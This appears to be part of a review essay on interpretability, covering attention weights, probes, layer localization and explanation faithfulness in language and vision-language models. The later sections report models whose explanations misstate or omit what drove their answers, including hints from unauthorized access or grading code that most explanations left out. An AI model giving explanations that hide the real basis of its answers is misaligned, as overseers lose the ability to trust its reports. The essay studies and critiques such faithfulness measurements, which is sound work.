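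Some of the original tests could not have shown much about whether a model uses what it attends to. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to weight every word equally, its F1 on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that doesn't depend on its attention weights will give the same answer when they change. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, however, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

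They then gave the weights to a simpler network that had no access to neighboring words. Arbitrary weights should not have helped this network. They also tested weights from a second model, which they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
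| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the alternative ones did much worse on three, so the original weights were not arbitrary. But the test shows that they picked out words useful for predicting the label, which is partly a fact about the texts. The original model might have attended to those words without its own prediction depending much on them. Like an overlap score, the test measures whether the selected words are the right ones for the task.

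*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later mathematical study, points out that both sides argued mainly from experiments. The points they agreed on are reason enough for an auditor to be cautious. An attention weight may be a useful clue to what a model relied on, but the auditor still has to change the input and see how the output changes.

### Seeing but not believing

The same question has also come up with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models divide a picture into small patches and process each one much like a word. People can draw a box around the part of the picture that contains the answer, so researchers can compare the model's attention inside and outside the box.

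Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the early layers attended mostly to the question and the deeper layers more to the picture. The deeper layers attended much more to patches inside the box than to patches outside it, even when the model answered wrongly. In one wrong answer, the model invented a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver" although it attended to the right region. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two terms often occur together in training text.

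They say that models "often" perceive the evidence when answering wrongly. But their figures are averages over all the wrong answers, and they don't report how many of those answers had attention in the right place. The average could be high even if attention was badly misplaced in some cases, as long as it was very concentrated on the evidence in others.

To find the layers that best locate the evidence, they took 100 examples and scored each layer by the chance that a random patch inside the box got more attention than a random patch outside it. Guessing would score 50%. They kept the top 10% of layers. With stray patches cleaned up, these layers scored 79–85% across six models, compared with 57–76% for the average of all layers.

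The result is a little less surprising because the layers were chosen for matching the human boxes. Their match shows that some part of the network finds the evidence, but the final answer may depend more on other layers, where the match is worse.

### What highlighting can show

Liu and colleagues used the selected layers to find the patches with high attention, darkened the rest of the picture, and had the model answer again. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 points. They conclude that the models had encoded the evidence but underused it.

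The improvement may have other causes. Darkening the rest of the picture removes distractions as well as emphasizing the evidence. The prompt also changed to include an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction may have helped by itself, since the answer in these tasks is usually text in the picture. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt with an instruction to focus on the most relevant evidence, and accuracy changed by less than a point for every model, but the wording of that prompt was different.

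For four of the eight models, the researchers took the highlights from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention, because extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory. One of these LLaVA models had the largest gain in the study, from 38.5% to 49.6%. This shows that the model could use a good hint from another model, but it doesn't show whether the model had already found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

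Even if highlighting alone caused those gains, they wouldn't show whether the model had ignored the evidence or had given it too little weight. Suppose the wrong answer scores 3, and the evidence originally contributes either 0 or 2 to the right answer's score. If highlighting raises that contribution to 4, the model switches to the right answer in both cases. Covering the evidence in the original picture can distinguish them. If the right answer's score falls, the model was using the evidence, even though its answer was wrong.

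This distinction also matters for faithfulness, because a model could truthfully list the evidence among the influences on its answer even if it gave that evidence too little weight, but not if it ignored the evidence.

### Attending to five rings and counting four

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth ring to the Audi logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones they averaged 17% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. People who saw the edited animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time.

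Vo and colleagues then looked at the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as it gave its count. In its last layer, the model attended strongly to all five Audi rings, yet it answered "4". They found similar cases with flags and three-legged birds, but present these as examples and don't say how common they are.

This result is less puzzling given how attention combines vectors. The attention weights add up to 1, so averaging five identical vectors gives the same result as averaging four. The rings' vectors will differ somewhat because each ring has its own position, but spreading attention over every ring doesn't by itself give the next layer a count.

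Removing the background more than doubled the models' accuracy, to 38%. The evidence was still there, so the models could evidently use it more when less of the picture suggested the usual answer. As with highlighting, this doesn't show how much the evidence had contributed to their answers before.

### Information a researcher can read out

Attention shows where a network draws information from. To find out what information is present, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable. But the probe is trained separately from the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information.

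Vo and colleagues trained probes inside a small vision-language model to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals. The table also shows a simpler test of whether the model could distinguish four rectangles from five.

| Where the answer comes from | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the output of the vision component | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language component | 89.1% | 100.0% |
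| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The information seems to have survived to the last layer without determining the answer. An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the probe may have partly learned to detect traces of editing. The rectangles were drawn as plain shapes, which avoids this problem, and the gap was still large.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, created a larger gap. They trained small models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check. They also trained the models to represent the correct claim in their internal vectors while writing the explanation. When the models described computer code, a probe recovered the facts about the code from these vectors 98.6% of the time.

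The explanations were nevertheless usually wrong. One model correctly labeled a sorting algorithm as taking time proportional to n², but its explanation described adding up a list in time proportional to n. Explanations stated the right time in only about 18% of cases, while guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time.

The researchers partly built in this outcome by training the models to write explanations that did not match the code, so it can't show how often ordinary models write false explanations while representing the truth internally. It does show that improving the internal representation doesn't repair the text. Ananthula and Kumarappan increased the weight of the added objective up to 10,000-fold, and the prose did not improve, because that objective never affected which words the model was trained to write.

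An experiment on a simpler task with invented data tested whether models used the information, by replacing the internal vectors of one explanation with those of another. The claim changed accordingly in 73–89% of cases for models with the added objective and 31% for a model without it. The same replacement in the final layer had no effect, because no later layer was left to carry the change to the claim. So information that influences the output at one point in a network may have no influence at another.

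### Finding where a decision is made

Some researchers go further and look for the layers that produce a particular mistake. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) did this for wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics, in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. By localization they mean finding the layers responsible for a decision, not finding the error in a text. In one example, a model wrote a minus where it needed a plus and answered 323 instead of 83, although the rest of its calculation was correct.

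They replayed the models' own solutions up to the critical sign and measured at each layer which sign was ahead. In 70–100% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted the internal direction associated with "minus" at the layers that seemed responsible, to see whether the model would write a plus. These are the results for one task, calculating determinants:

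| Model | Wrong signs decided in the last quarter | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs flipped in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% |

Phi-4 had the highest share of late decisions and was by far the hardest to change. On the other task, integration by parts, the same edit flipped 13 of 14 new cases for Llama but only about 4% for Phi-4. A random edit of the same size flipped one of 923 cases across all the models, so general disruption does not explain the successful flips.

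Calling Phi-4 the "best-localized" model overstates the result, though. The measure only checks whether the decision came in the last quarter of the network, and Phi-4 spread the work over about 15 layers. Its preference for the written sign was also unusually strong. When the researchers adjusted the size of the edit for each case, about half of Phi-4's signs did flip. An edit can therefore fail to change the output because it was too weak or missed some of the layers, even if the model uses the information.

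The last column of the table is more informative about error detection. In the four models that responded, the edit flipped an even larger share of minus signs in correct solutions than in wrong ones. The direction represented "minus" but did not distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. The researchers had found the layers where the models produced their mistakes, but those layers produced correct signs in much the same way. Similarly, the clinical models quoted a sentence whether or not it contained an error, and both problems were visible only in the correct cases.

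### Training a model to point correctly

An obvious remedy for a model that attends to the wrong place is to train it on the marked evidence. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) examined this remedy in image classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading features of their training images. The classifiers were given masks during training that marked the features an expert considered important.

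The classifiers became more accurate on pictures that lacked the misleading pattern, but the methods that moved the attribution maps closest to the experts' marks did not consistently improve accuracy. Viviano and colleagues suggest that where a model attends may not always be the cause of its poor performance. A classifier could, for example, attend to the right region but respond to the wrong property of it. Better overlap after training is therefore not enough to explain why a model improved, or to show that it now uses the evidence properly.

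Training a model to point to objects as part of its answer can have a larger effect. Vo and colleagues tested three models whose makers had trained them to output the coordinates of objects. These models averaged 36% on the edited pictures, about twice the score of the much larger commercial models. Instructing the commercial models to locate each leg and then count raised their accuracy on animals by less than one point.

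The researchers counted the points produced by Moondream, the smallest of the three models, and used that number as its answer. The answer therefore had to follow from the points, much as TIGERScore's rating has to follow from its list of penalties. Moondream counted animal legs correctly 74% of the time but scored 0% on grids with one unusual cell, so an answer guaranteed to follow from the points can still be wrong if the points are wrong.

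The other two models, both called Molmo, could point or not, and pointed on about half the questions. On the animals, the larger one scored 90% when it pointed, compared with 49% overall. But on chess pieces, the smaller one scored 8% when it pointed, compared with 24% overall. The models may have pointed mainly on certain kinds of question, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pointing. A fairer test would make the same model answer each question with and without pointing, or move one of its points and check whether the count changes.

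Ananthula and Kumarappan propose rewarding the text of an explanation when a program confirms it, but they haven't tested this. It would probably make explanations more accurate, but an accurate explanation can still have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Similarly, Somov and colleagues found that training made models' verdicts agree with their checklists much more often, but didn't make the verdicts any more likely to follow a checklist that had been edited.

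### Feeding the attribution back into the explanation

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, try to make a model's explanation reflect what it relied on instead of what is correct. They use the hint test on multiple-choice questions, but ask the model for its reasons only after it has switched to the hinted answer.

Their method works in three steps:

1. An attribution method traces the answer back through the network and gives each word of the question a relevance score, R, between 0 and 1.
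2. While the model writes its explanation, the researchers add αR to the attention that each new word pays to the question. They do this in three middle layers.
3. They set α as high as they can before the text becomes repetitive. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.06.

If the hint decided the answer, it should get a high relevance score, and the extra attention should make the model more likely to mention it. The table shows how often explanations credited the hint before and after the intervention, with 1,000 switched answers for each kind of hint.

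| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B, general question | Llama 3.1 8B, asked about hints | Qwen 2.5 7B, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained through unauthorized access | 9% → 16% | 48% → 62% | 14% → 30% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3% → 10% | 7% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| A professor's opinion | 36% → 48% | 59% → 66% | 66% → 69% |
| Answer in grading code | 3% → 11% | 25% → 26% | 14% → 17% |

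The rates rose in every case, but most explanations still left out the hint in six of the eight Llama tests and three of the four Qwen tests. Asking Llama explicitly about outside hints often raised the rate more than the intervention did. For unauthorized access, asking raised it from 9% to 48%, while the intervention raised it only to 16%. But an auditor can't always ask this, because it requires already suspecting a hint.

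Llama was also much less likely to disclose a hint's influence when citing the source would have sounded like a poor reason for the answer. It credited a professor in 21% of the answers that the professor's hint had changed, but credited a taxi driver in only 2% of the answers that the taxi driver's hint had changed. With the intervention, these rates rose to 44% and 13%.

Alon and colleagues also tried replacing the attribution scores with a summary of the model's attention across its layers, but this helped less than the attribution scores did. That fits Jain and Wallace's argument that attention weights alone are a poor guide to what produced an answer, although here too the comparison is of which scores lead the model to mention the hint.

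The hint changed the answer in every scored case, so a method that made the model always cite the hint as the reason for its answer would score 100%. The evaluation lacks a comparison with questions where the hint was present but made no difference. If the attribution scores are accurate, the intervention shouldn't increase mentions of the hint on those questions. If they are inaccurate, the intervention will push the model to name a cause that had no effect, and its explanation will look more candid.
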